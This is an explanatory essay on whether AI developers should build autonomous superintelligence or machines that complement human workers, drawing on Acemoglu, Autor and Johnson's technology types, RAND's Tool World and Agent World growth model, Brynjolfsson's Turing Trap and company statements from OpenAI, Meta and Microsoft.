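# Superintelligence or machines that complement people, and how markets decide which AI gets built

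## Two aims for building AI, and the terms needed to compare them

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) can aim to build machines that match or exceed people at every sort of mental work and do that work alone, or machines that make people's own work and judgement more valuable. Computer scientists have pursued both aims since the middle of the twentieth century. Economists, AI researchers and the companies that build AI disagree about which aim deserves funding. Some doubt that anyone can choose, because competition between firms and between countries may decide the outcome.

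In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, the economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) describe three imaginary AI products for people who inspect and repair aircraft. The Automator uses cameras, microphones and heat sensors on a hard hat to guide an untrained person through the job. That person only needs to know how to handle basic tools and follow directions. The Assistant works with a trained mechanic, who uploads photographs, diagnostic data and field notes. The product asks further questions, recommends tests and repairs, and completes the regulatory paperwork, so that the mechanic can take on rare faults and harder diagnoses. Liftoff uses simulations to teach aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, which almost nobody has experience doing yet.

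All three products help return an aircraft to service, but they affect mechanics' pay very differently. The United States had 161,000 of these mechanics in 2024, with median pay of $79,000, and that pay depends on training and federal certification that few people have. An airline with the Automator no longer needs that training, so it has no reason to pay for it. Acemoglu and colleagues expect pay to fall even if the airline hires more people. The Assistant makes a trained mechanic more useful, though it also helps novices compete with veterans for the difficult work. Liftoff undercuts almost nobody because the trade is so new. The products are hypothetical, so they can't show what airlines will buy, but they do show that designers can pursue the same goal, a plane fit to fly, in quite different ways.

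### What a machine does to the value of work

Automation means a machine does a task that a person used to do, as when a robot installs the electrical cable in a new office block. Augmentation means a machine helps a person do a task better or do one they couldn't do before, and the mechanic's Assistant does both.

Economists call a machine a complement if it raises the value of human work, and a substitute if it takes the place of that work, which tends to lower its value. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) gives the bulldozer as an example of a complement, because an employer will pay far more for a worker who drives one than for a worker with a shovel. The same machine can be a substitute for some people and a complement to others. The spinning machines of the Industrial Revolution replaced hand spinners, but the cheap yarn they produced increased the demand for weavers. Factories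 then mechanised weaving as well, and weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the nineteenth century, as Acemoglu and colleagues recount.

A tool that augments workers does not always complement them, because prices can change too. Suppose a better tool lets an electrician install twice as much cable in a day, and the price of each installation then drops by 60 percent. The electrician's daily takings fall by a fifth, even though the tool only made the electrician more productive. By contrast, jet engines let each pilot carry many more passengers over many more miles, and demand for flights grew so much that airlines employed more pilots than before. Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five types to distinguish such cases.

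| Type of technology | Example | Effect on the value of workers' expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: workers do their existing tasks better | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down, depending on prices |
| Capital-augmenting: an existing machine improves | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down, depending on prices |
| Automation: a machine takes over a task | A robot that installs cable | Down |
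| Expertise-levelling: less specialised workers can do a specialist's task | A pulse oximeter, which reads blood oxygen through the skin | Up for the newcomers, possibly down for the specialists |
| New-task creation: work appears that did not exist before | Ethernet and fibre-optic networks, which electricians must plan and maintain | Up |

In everyday use, "augmentation" covers every row except automation, but only one of those four rows, new-task creation, reliably benefits workers. A company that advertises an AI product as an assistant has therefore said little about wages. In new-task creation, technology creates new kinds of work for people. Data science is a recent example. The job title dates from about 2008, and by 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists with median earnings of $113,000.

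The same economists also qualify the automation row, using screenwriters as an example. Screenwriters welcomed word processors, which automated part of their work. Generative AI automates another part, and resistance to it figured in the 2023 writers' strike. Studios pay screenwriters for their skill at making stories, which stays scarce when a machine takes over the retyping but not when it drafts the story. So it matters which task a machine takes over and how much of a worker's pay depends on that task.

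### Intelligence, autonomy and the value of work are separate questions

People who argue about AI often conflate how intelligent a system is, how much it acts on its own, and whether it raises or lowers the value of human work.

Intelligence is hard to measure on a single scale. Brynjolfsson points out that a 1970s pocket calculator beats any human at multiplication, and that a chimpanzee beats us at some short-term memory tasks. Two terms nevertheless describe the upper end of AI capability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work. A single such system could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and write its software at least as well as its staff. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. It would have the kind of lead over top physicists, lawyers and generals that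 chess programs already have over grandmasters.

Two people can agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because definitions of AGI set different thresholds. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compared nine definitions and proposed a scale of performance levels. "Competent AGI" performs at or above the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and "Expert AGI" reaches the 90th percentile. They measure each skill against people who have it, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. Most of the well-known definitions correspond to the "Competent" level, but OpenAI's is two levels higher.

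Autonomy concerns who decides and who acts. Tool AI informs or assists a person, who decides and acts. A route planner is a tool because it suggests a route that the driver can take or ignore. An agent plans and acts towards a goal without a person approving each step. A self-driving car is an agent because the passenger chooses the destination and the car drives there. The mechanic's Automator falls between the two, because the software makes all the decisions and the mechanic carries them out.

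A developer can set autonomy separately from intelligence. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to operate without user involvement. The paper describes five levels of autonomy using the same AI model, with the same capabilities and software tools, and the same request to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At the first level, the user is the "operator", who plans the research and does the reading while the system suggests search terms, summarises reports on demand and completes lines of code. At the second, the user and system divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it. At the third, the system plans and carries out the research, and the user becomes a "consultant" who can comment and ask for changes but can't take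 over the work. The user is an approver at the fourth level and an observer at the fifth.

A system can also have little ability and a lot of autonomy. Feng and colleagues mention a program that can only do arithmetic but runs unsupervised in the background all day.

This argument is about what designers could do and doesn't predict what they will do. A weak system can safely run alone only on simple tasks, so more ability makes more autonomy practical, and Morris and colleagues therefore expect the two to rise together. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that most existing tests of autonomy measure ability instead, which makes the two easy to confuse. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes a trade-off in which a system gains autonomy only as people direct and check it less often or less strictly.

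The effect on the value of work doesn't depend on either of the other two. A bulldozer has no intelligence, yet it raises its driver's wage. A pulse oximeter has barely more, but it let medical technicians measure blood oxygen in moments, a task that had required someone to draw the blood, a laboratory worker to analyse it and a doctor or nurse to read the result.

Ride-hailing is the most instructive case because apps such as Uber were strictly tools. They told drivers where to go, and people did all the driving. But taxi drivers had been paid partly for knowing a city's streets, and the apps let anyone with a car, a licence and a phone compete with them. Between 2000 and 2018 the number of taxi and chauffeur drivers in the United States rose by around 60 percent, while their earnings fell relative to the national average. Acemoglu and colleagues think the apps probably explain both changes.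 So a route planner can lower the value of a driver's expertise before self-driving cars replace any drivers. Conversely, a fully automatic system may raise the value of other people's work. If robots repaired planes faster than mechanics do, for example, pilots would spend less time on the ground.

### Where the two aims come from

Alan Turing, the British mathematician, proposed the best-known test for the first aim in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and tries to tell which is the man and which the woman; then a machine takes the man's part. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. A machine does well at the game by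 resembling a person, weaknesses included. In one of the sample exchanges, the player takes about half a minute to add two five-digit numbers and gets the answer wrong by 100, presumably on purpose. A machine that did something useful but quite unlike human thought would get no credit for it. Turing called this objection a strong one but set it aside, and he ended the paper hoping that machines would "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields".

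In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford University, proposed replacing Turing's game with an "employment test", which the Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* quotes. The test would measure progress by the fraction of people's ordinary jobs that AI programs could perform. In *The Future of Work*, Nilsson described his own field as "strong AI", whose goal is to automate every mental or physical task that humans can do. He called systems that merely help people "weak AI". He expected businesses to replace workers with cheaper machines without hesitation and lasting unemployment to follow, and he wanted changes to the economic system that would spread the new wealth.

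OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, turned this research goal into a corporate mission. Its 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ..." and commits to ensuring that such systems benefit all of humanity. The definition covers all three questions by requiring high autonomy and high ability and by using paid work as the yardstick. Morris and colleagues object that it leaves out abilities with no clear price, such as emotional intelligence, and that it seems to require a system to be earning money, when law or custom might keep a capable system from doing so.

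The second aim is almost as old. In 1957 J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who became one of the founders of interactive computing, recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, such as spending hours plotting graphs that he could then read at a glance. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) therefore proposed that people set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers do the routine work in between. Licklider distinguished this partnership from systems that engineers had tried and failed to make fully automatic, in which "the men who remain are there more to help than to be helped", like the untrained worker under the Automator's hard hat.

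Licklider conceded that machines alone might eventually outdo the brain at most of its functions, but he defended symbiosis between people and computers as the best use of the time before then. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines could do much military problem-solving by themselves by 1980. He reckoned this left five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might turn out to be ten or five hundred.

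Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, set no such limit. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) defined his subject as increasing a person's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems, including ones that had seemed insoluble. His example is an architect who designs a building on screen with a computer he calls the "clerk". The architect chooses the layout, walls and fittings. The computer redraws the view, looks things up in catalogues and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart treated the trained person, tools, language and methods as a single unit to improve, and he expected gains to continue for as long as any of the sciences behind them advanced. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'*, research and "market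 forces" went a very different way. The institute exists to promote his ideas, so it is not neutral, but its complaint anticipates the view that markets, not designers, decide what gets built.

By 2026 OpenAI was stating both aims. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), its chief executive, lists "empowerment" among the company's commitments and prefers a future in which people at large hold the power of AI to one in which a few firms control superintelligence. About six weeks later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want" and gave people the lasting role of deciding what is worth doing. *Built for broad benefit* also lists an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's three main goals, alongside a personal AGI for everyone on Earth, and describes the incentives of commercial and national competition as "hard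 to escape". Perhaps the two aims are compatible, with machines doing the research and people choosing its purposes, but this would still automate the work of people whose job is to do research.

### What AI could do by late 2026

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots "Emerging AGI", their lowest level for AI. By December 2026 the leading systems worked as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. AI had also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but its performance remained uneven across tasks. Altman and Pachocki expected that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of the research at their company, alongside human researchers.

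People disagree about what kind of AI to build next. One group wants the most capable autonomous AI that developers can make, because they expect machines that surpass us to bring discoveries and wealth that no assistant could. A second group wants machines that keep people necessary. Some in this group want to avoid what Brynjolfsson calls the Turing Trap, in which workers lose bargaining power to machines that imitate them. Others are concerned about safety, which is the reason for the writer and philanthropist Holden Karnofsky's proposal to build tool AI instead of agents. A third group argues that there is no real choice, since firms and countries that adopt the cheaper or stronger machine will overtake those that refuse it.

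## The case for building the most capable autonomous AI

People are scarce, and each can attend to only so much in a day. Advocates of the most capable autonomous AI argue that this shortage of human attention limits how much the world can make and discover, and that only machines that work without anyone's attention can end it.

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded the job-automation start-up Mechanize, illustrate the point with two ways to clean a room. An inventor could give a cleaner a better vacuum or a robotic arm that picks up rubbish, or could build a robot that cleans the whole room by itself. However good the vacuum is, somebody has to use it. If it doubles a cleaner's speed, a thousand rooms still take half as many hours of human work, so the supply of cleaners still limits how many rooms get cleaned. A robot manufacturer can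 avoid that limit by making a thousand robots.

Barnett and colleagues apply this reasoning to virtually every job, and they expect the greatest benefits from automating the industries that produce new inventions. They hope for cures that would greatly extend billions of lives, an end to chronic pain, sharper minds, control over our own moods, and material abundance. They also think full automation is inevitable, but the case for wanting it doesn't depend on that prediction. If automated research would cure diseases sooner, then delaying it to protect jobs would also delay the cures, and some patients would die waiting. This is a serious argument, and appealing to the dignity of work doesn't answer it.

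The essay says much less about costs. It claims that the upside "will likely far exceed the costs" but estimates neither, and it doesn't explain how people who no longer earn wages would pay for the cures. The prospect of cures is also a much stronger reason to automate medical research than to automate screenwriting. Mechanize has an interest in the answer, since the essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers.

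### Early evidence of the benefits

When Barnett and colleagues wrote, most of these benefits were forecasts. The companies that build AI can now point to some early results.

*Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) reports that Microsoft's system MAI-DxO solved 85 percent of the diagnostic puzzles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* prints in every issue. Doctors solved about 20 percent at best and needed many more expensive tests. Mustafa Suleyman runs Microsoft's AI division, so he is not a neutral judge. The puzzles also have known answers, so a high score is evidence of skill at diagnosis, not of new medical knowledge.

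Biology offers an example closer to discovery. Biohub, a research organisation that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, started with his wife, has released AI models of cells and proteins. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg wrote that these models are helping scientists make discoveries and design drugs. Scientists at Biohub still do the research and the models assist them, so the example supports building better tools at least as well as it supports replacing researchers.

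The famous mathematical problems that AI had solved by late 2026 are better evidence that machines can find what people could not. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof and nobody has to run an experiment. A new drug must go through trials in patients, which take years no matter how quickly a machine finds it.

### RAND's model of two economies

Sytsma (2025), working at the American research organisation RAND, estimated how much richer autonomous machines might make us. *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential* compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI systems work alone, do any job at least as well as a person, and multiply. Sytsma intended these as extremes and expects reality to fall between them.

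Both economies produce goods from capital, such as machines and buildings, and from labour, which technology makes more productive. The equations for total output, Y, differ in one term:

Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65

Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × (L + ωN))^0.65

K is the capital stock, A the level of technology, L the number of human workers and N the number of AI agents doing ordinary work. Each agent can do the work of ω people, where ω is between one and ten. With these exponents, doubling labour alone raises output by about 57 percent. Labour would take more than a century to double in Tool World, where the workforce grows with the population at 0.5 to 0.7 percent a year, but firms in Agent World can double it by buying computers.

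The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware society buys and how much each agent needs. Sytsma assumes that society spends between 0.3 and 10 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) on this hardware, and that its price falls by 15 percent a year, which would make it about 96 percent cheaper by 2045. Starting sometime between 2026 and 2030, agents can also help create more agents, so their number may grow faster than the amount of hardware.

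Sytsma models AI's role in research separately, following economists who find that new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so a fixed number of researchers makes slower and slower progress. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10 to 90 percent more productive. In Agent World, agents join the research workforce, and each produces as many ideas as one to 20 people. This creates a loop in which better technology raises output, some of the output pays for more computers, and the computers run more agents that do research.

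Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, each time drawing new values from the assumed ranges and starting both worlds from the same point.

| Economy | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

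Agent World's economy grew faster than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, and by 2.6 points in the median run. By 2045 its GDP was on average about 3.6 times Tool World's, though Sytsma also summarizes the ratio as three times and as nearly four. A few runs with explosive growth raise this average, including some in which Agent World's economy ends up several orders of magnitude larger. After twenty years at the median growth rates, it would be only about 1.7 times as large, which is probably a better guide to a typical run.

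The gains also depended heavily on how much of the research agents did. Growth barely improved when agents made up less than a quarter of researchers. When they made up at least 90 percent, Sytsma variously puts Agent World's lead by 2045 at more than 15, 25 and 30 percentage points a year. Even then, productivity growth slowed in the late 2030s as ideas became harder to find, and it recovered only when there were enough agents to make up for this. If the model is right, a cautious mixture of people and agents gives up most of the benefit.

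In about 2 percent of runs, Tool World grew faster than Agent World, by roughly a tenth of a percentage point a year. Sytsma attributes this to agents being few and inefficient in those runs. The equations are probably another reason, because they include a boost to human researchers from AI tools in Tool World but not in Agent World. A country that allowed agents could presumably keep its tools, so these runs are poor evidence that a country would grow faster with tools alone.

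### How much of the gap comes from the assumptions

Sytsma calls Agent World's lead "unsurprising", because the model ties Tool World, but not Agent World, to the growth of the human population. The simulations assume that human attention is the limit that matters and estimate what removing it would be worth, so they can't be used to test that assumption.

A less obvious assumption is that tools help only researchers. The Tool World equation leaves out tools that make an accountant or a mechanic faster, because AI affects ordinary work in it only through the general level of technology. Sytsma cites estimates that AI tools raise productivity by 14 to 60 percent across a range of occupations. If every worker in Tool World gained that much, output under the production equation would be 9 to 36 percent higher, before any extra investment. The gap implied by the median growth rates is about 65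 percent, so the top of that range would close more than half of it. People in Agent World could use the same tools, which would reduce the correction, but the published figures almost certainly understate the benefits of assistants.

Sytsma makes generous assumptions about Agent World. The model assumes that developers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people want, and that the transition costs nothing. People who lose their jobs to agents move smoothly into other work or enjoy their leisure, and no political backlash slows the adoption of agents. The model also treats agents as perfect substitutes for human workers. Sytsma acknowledges that studies of existing AI suggest it complements people instead, and that if this continued, the size of the human workforce would limit Agent World too.

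The model's results depend most on how many agents a unit of computing can run. Sytsma's highest value for this is a thousand times the lowest, and there is no direct evidence for any value in between. Some other choices may understate the gains. For instance, the simulations stop in 2045, and they allow AI to make ideas only slightly easier or harder to find. The estimated size of the gains is not much better than a guess, but the direction of the result is hard to dispute, because an economy that can manufacture capable workers should grow faster than one that has to wait for them to be born.

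### What would justify forgoing agents

Sytsma also asked how valuable Tool World's other advantages would have to be to make up for its slower growth. These could include greater safety, more stability or a fairer distribution of income, none of which the model includes.

In the calculation, a planner must choose between the two worlds without knowing which of the 1,000 runs will come true. Sytsma calculated the guaranteed sum that the planner would accept in place of the gamble in each world, and then how much extra output Tool World would need to match the other world. A planner who hardly minds risk would want 23 percent more, worth about 2.8 times GDP in 2025. A very cautious planner would accept 10 percent more, or about 1.2 times GDP, because cautious planners give less weight to the few runs in which growth explodes.

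Sytsma calls this a relatively modest threshold, which is true if autonomous AI carries any real chance of catastrophe. No run includes a disaster, so the planner's caution concerns only the difference between slow and fast growth. The price also rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP if the growth lead continues after 2045.

In the median case, allowing agents to start multiplying a year earlier is worth about 60 percent of GDP. At that rate, safety rules that delayed agents by two years would cost roughly as much as the cautious planner would pay to avoid Agent World altogether. This is the best quantitative support for Barnett and colleagues' view that waiting is expensive, though it depends on all the model's assumptions.

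### Companies that claim both aims

Some companies say they can build superintelligence and keep people at the centre of the economy. Zuckerberg made this promise in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* in July 2025. He contrasted Meta with others in the industry who, he said, want to automate all valuable work, after which humanity would "live on a dole of its output". Meta would instead give everyone a personal superintelligence to help them pursue their own goals.

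Zuckerberg developed the idea in Meta's August 2026 essay, which critics derided as fantastical, according to Fortune (2026). He now presented invention rather than automation as the main contribution of superintelligence. He acknowledged that jobs depend on whether automation or individuals' abilities advance faster, but thought that individuals might well keep up. He appealed to "recent statistics" without naming any. He also argued that because computing power will always be finite, people will get more from using it to invent valuable things than to automate existing jobs.

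That last argument is weaker than it looks. Meta plans to auction computing capacity, and an employer who can use it to save a salary may well outbid someone with an idea for an invention. And if computing becomes as cheap as Sytsma assumes, there may be enough for both.

Meta's commitment is mainly about who gets the machines. Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people and a personal agent that works around the clock. The Jerusalem Post's *Zuckerberg launches 'personal superintelligence' plan, Muse agent* describes an early product that can use other apps to send emails and make payments, and that is part of an effort to earn money beyond advertising. By the definitions used earlier, this product is an agent, not a tool, and its owner can use it instead of hiring someone. Zuckerberg expects small groups to run companies "at significant scale", and he is betting that enough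 new companies will form to make up for the smaller staffs. In one of his examples, everybody has a superintelligent lawyer, which would empower clients but which human lawyers might reasonably call automation.

Microsoft promised to limit the systems it builds. In a November 2025 essay, Suleyman proposed a "humanist superintelligence" that would "support and grow human roles, not take them away", with systems that focus on particular problems, tend towards a single domain and have restricted autonomy. His main example was medicine, where he expected doctors to welcome the support of a system like MAI-DxO. But a hospital could also use such a system to employ fewer doctors, and Suleyman did not name any job that Microsoft would decline to automate or set a maximum level of autonomy.

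Suleyman also rejected the idea of a race to AGI, but Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) interpreted the project as a sign that Microsoft meant to catch up in that race. Microsoft's later products are broader than the essay's language suggests. The web page for Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* advertises a general reasoning model, an agentic coding model, and models for speech and images.

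Microsoft's code, released as a draft in September 2026, is the closest either company has come to turning its slogan into rules. KIRO 7's *Microsoft’s new ‘Humanist AI’ rules ban weapons, demand human control* (2026) quotes its central promise that "Humanist AI is built to support people, not to replace them". Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the 37-page draft will guide the development of models from 2027. Microsoft will then have to follow the code in a market that Suleyman had already described as intensely competitive. He conceded in 2025 that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely, and he thought companies and governments would have to coordinate to prevent that.

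## The economic case for machines that complement people

Economists who share Microsoft's stated preference for AI that supports people worry about those whose work loses its value once machines can do it, and about whether those people could still claim a share of what the machines produce. These economists rarely argue that automation makes a country poorer.

### The Turing Trap

Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks workers might have no way to claim a share of the wealth AI creates. His paper *The Turing Trap* begins with machines that imitate human abilities. An employer who can buy a machine that does a worker's job can replace the worker, and Brynjolfsson expects that many will.

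Workers who are easy to replace have less bargaining power. Brynjolfsson explains this with the theory of incomplete contracts, which holds that no contract can cover everything that might happen. When something happens that the contract doesn't cover, whoever controls an asset the business needs can hold out for better terms. Much of what businesses need has always been knowledge in people's heads, which nobody else can own. A purchasing manager who knows every supplier can ask for a raise, or for a say in how the firm operates. If software contains the same knowledge, the software's owner can copy it, sell it or use it to run many firms.

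Even if a government taxed a fully automated economy and paid everyone a generous income, the recipients would have nothing that the owners of the machines needed, and the owners' wealth would give them political influence. If the payments later shrank, the recipients could do little about it. Brynjolfsson calls this a trap because people who had lost their power would have no way to regain it.

The first step is weaker than it seems, because a machine can replace a person's knowledge without resembling the person. Ride-hailing apps are nothing like taxi drivers, yet they made knowledge of a city's streets nearly worthless. Avoiding human-like AI would therefore not be enough to avoid the trap.

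The political step is the most doubtful. Retired people do no paid work either, and democracies pay them pensions, partly because they vote. But pensioners also have allies among workers, who expect pensions of their own and can strike. Nobody knows how well votes alone would protect a population whose labour had become unnecessary.

### Cheaper pots or new products

Brynjolfsson also claims that augmentation ultimately creates more wealth than automation does. This would matter even to someone who didn't care how a country shares its wealth.

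Brynjolfsson imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had built machines 3,500 years ago that did all his countrymen's work, from herding sheep to chanting over the sick. The Greeks would have had endless leisure and free pottery, but they would have been far poorer and less healthy than we are. Automating existing tasks makes existing things cheaper, but people can gain only so much from cheaper pots. Most of the value economies have created since then came from goods that no ancient king could buy. His modern example is Amazon. Robot cashiers would have saved bookshops a little money, whereas Amazon offered far more books, with customer reviews, at any hour of the day.

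Brynjolfsson's Daedalus thought experiment works only if the list of tasks stays fixed. Inventing things was one of the jobs in Daedalus's Greece, and a machine that also did that job would have gone on to produce new goods. The founders of Mechanize want AI to automate invention for this reason. Brynjolfsson's claim is persuasive about robot cashiers but much less so about machines that can do research. A weaker version still seems right. A company that looks only for jobs to eliminate will probably miss opportunities to create new products.

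### Why new work is the safest bet

Augmentation can still leave workers worse off. Electricians, for example, would earn less if their prices fell faster than their output rose. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask how each of their five types of technology divides work between people and machines. This division affects labour's share of income, the part paid to workers rather than to the owners of machines and buildings.

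Labour-augmenting and capital-augmenting technologies don't change who does what, so labour's share of income hardly moves. Automation lowers that share by taking tasks from people. Expertise-levelling tools move tasks from one group of workers to another, so they could raise or lower it. Only new-task creation reliably raises labour's share, because it gives people work that nobody was doing before and doesn't expose existing workers to new competition for their jobs.

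New work also tends to pay well, at least at first, because few people know how to do it. School crossing guards in the United States typically earn about $40,000 a year. Air traffic controllers, who do a similar job for aircraft, earn about $145,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in one to three days, but a controller needs years of classes followed by thousands of hours of apprenticeship.

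New jobs that anyone can do are less valuable to workers. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, and the pay was low because the skills were plentiful. Acemoglu and two colleagues describe these jobs as closer to "more work" than to "new work". But if badly paid new jobs don't really count as new work, the claim that new work is good for workers is partly true by definition. In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans doubted that anyone knows what the three mean by "pro-worker".

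The historical evidence for the claim is stronger. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 worked in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. Labour's share of income in the United States rose during the first eight decades of the twentieth century, although firms were automating throughout. It has fallen since, most steeply in manufacturing, where it went from 74 percent of value added in 1981 to 46 percent in 2016. Acemoglu and colleagues think new work is by far the largest reason automation did not lower the share earlier.

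However, the workers who benefit from new tasks aren't always the ones whom machines displace. Before 1980, much of the new work was skilled factory and office work that displaced workers could do. After 1980, it was more often professional, technical or managerial, and frequently required a degree that a former machinist or clerk didn't have.

In *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), an episode of Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen told Acemoglu that he saw little to worry about. American wages are high, and by his reckoning labour's share of national income has slipped only from 62 to 60 percent, counting pay in company shares. Acemoglu replied that new tasks had driven wage growth in the decades after the Second World War more than automation had. When robots spread through American factories in the 1990s and 2000s without enough new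 work being created, the wages of welders and painters fell. Japanese and South Korean carmakers also bought robots, but they redesigned jobs to create new tasks.

Cowen's figure is a useful corrective because the national fall looks much less alarming than the fall in manufacturing. But a small national change can hide large losses for particular groups. Cowen also pointed out that many new tasks come from machines. This was a point of complete agreement with Acemoglu, who wants AI to produce both automation and new tasks and whose complaint is about the balance between them.

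There is still little evidence that AI itself creates good new work. Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment, has an AI assistant that reportedly halves the time its engineers need to write maintenance reports. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the assistant to raise demand for engineers and electricians, but they have no data on wages.

The economists have better evidence from a Chinese delivery platform, whose couriers must often phone customers to get into buildings. Couriers with hearing impairments received more bad reviews than others with similar experience. In 2024 the platform's developers added a chatbot that converts speech to text and text to speech, and these couriers then outperformed their colleagues. The chatbot benefited people with few other options, but it helped them do work that already existed, so by the economists' own definitions it looks more like expertise-levelling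 than new-task creation.

### Why a collaborator can afford mistakes

A company might like the idea of complementary machines and still prefer to save a salary by replacing a worker. Acemoglu and colleagues argue on engineering grounds that present-day AI is often too unreliable to replace an expert but reliable enough to help one. Nobody would accept a spreadsheet that sometimes made up its numbers, because it has to do the calculations on its own. But a tool can help an expert without being able to do the expert's job, as a stethoscope helps a doctor diagnose.

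An AI that replaces an expert has to be more reliable than one that works with the expert. Suppose, for illustration, that replacing the expert saves $50 per decision and that a serious mistake costs $10,000. The replacement is worth buying only if it makes fewer than one extra serious mistake per 200 decisions. A collaborator could be wrong ten times as often and still be worth its price, provided the expert catches most of its mistakes without spending too long looking.

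Acemoglu knows the problem from experience, because an injury to his arms made him an early user of the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking in 1997. He describes this in a July 2026 essay for *The Humanist Review of AI*, which Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026) presents in Chinese. The program was already about 95 percent accurate, and its makers later advertised 99 percent. At 99 percent, a 200-word email would still contain about two wrong words, and somebody has to proofread it because one wrong word can change the meaning of a sentence.

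Autor and Manyika (2025), in *A Better Way to Think About AI*, argue that a machine designed to replace an expert also makes a bad assistant if it falls short. They compare starting with flawed automation and improving it over time to jumping halfway across a canyon. Their main example is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice disabled the aircraft's airspeed sensors, and the autopilot switched itself off, as designed. The pilots, who had little recent practice in flying by hand, suddenly had to do so while making sense of at least nineteen warnings and cautions. They stalled the aircraft, although it could still fly normally.

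A heads-up display avoids this sudden handover. It shows the plane's speed, direction and pitch on a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight, while the pilot keeps flying. If the display fails, the pilot's hands are already on the controls. Airlines have found that planes have fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with these displays than when the planes land automatically. But pilots typically use the displays only at crucial moments, such as landing in poor visibility, so the example doesn't show that collaboration is better for the whole flight. Autor and Manyika don't claim that it is, and they point out that people don't want to collaborate with some automatic systems, such as a car's gearbox.

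The reliability argument weakens as machines improve. In August 2025, Autor and Google's Manyika expected that AI would not be ready to replace experts for most of the next decade, but they thought it might eventually make driving licences obsolete. Acemoglu and colleagues say only that the core tasks of teachers, health workers and craft workers are unsuited to full automation "at least at present". They also list coding and medical diagnosis among the work AI seems likely to automate.

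Software also shows that automation doesn't always have to be nearly flawless. By December 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. It still made mistakes, but automated tests can easily catch many of them before they do harm. The argument for machines that complement experts is much stronger in surgery, where a mistake may be impossible to undo. It also assumes that the expert improves on what the machine would do alone, which isn't guaranteed. In a study that Autor and Manyika cite, an AI tool did not make radiologists more accurate on average.

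### Two kinds of intelligence

Acemoglu (2026) has another reason to expect people and machines to work well together, which doesn't depend on the error rate of any particular system. In *Not All Is Well with AI*, a talk at the World Bank, he said that AGI would be the natural goal if machine intelligence were just like ours. But people learn from a few examples, form hypotheses, test them and learn from one another, while machines learn from enormous collections of data and find patterns no person would have time to look for. Both make things up, but people are better at discarding their bad ideas, which makes their inventions a source of creativity. He concludes that people and machines are more likely to be complements than substitutes.

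In the July essay he compares them to Apple co-founders Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak. Jobs understood design and marketing, Wozniak understood engineering, and it would have been a mistake for either to try to replace the other.

Differences like these make a partnership possible but don't guarantee that it will last. Cars work very differently from horses but replaced them because they did the same job better. An employer who needs a contract drafted cares about the contract and its price, not how many examples the drafter learned from. The difference that Acemoglu emphasises can also shrink. In mathematics, a proof-checking program can reject an AI system's bad ideas, so a human no longer has to.

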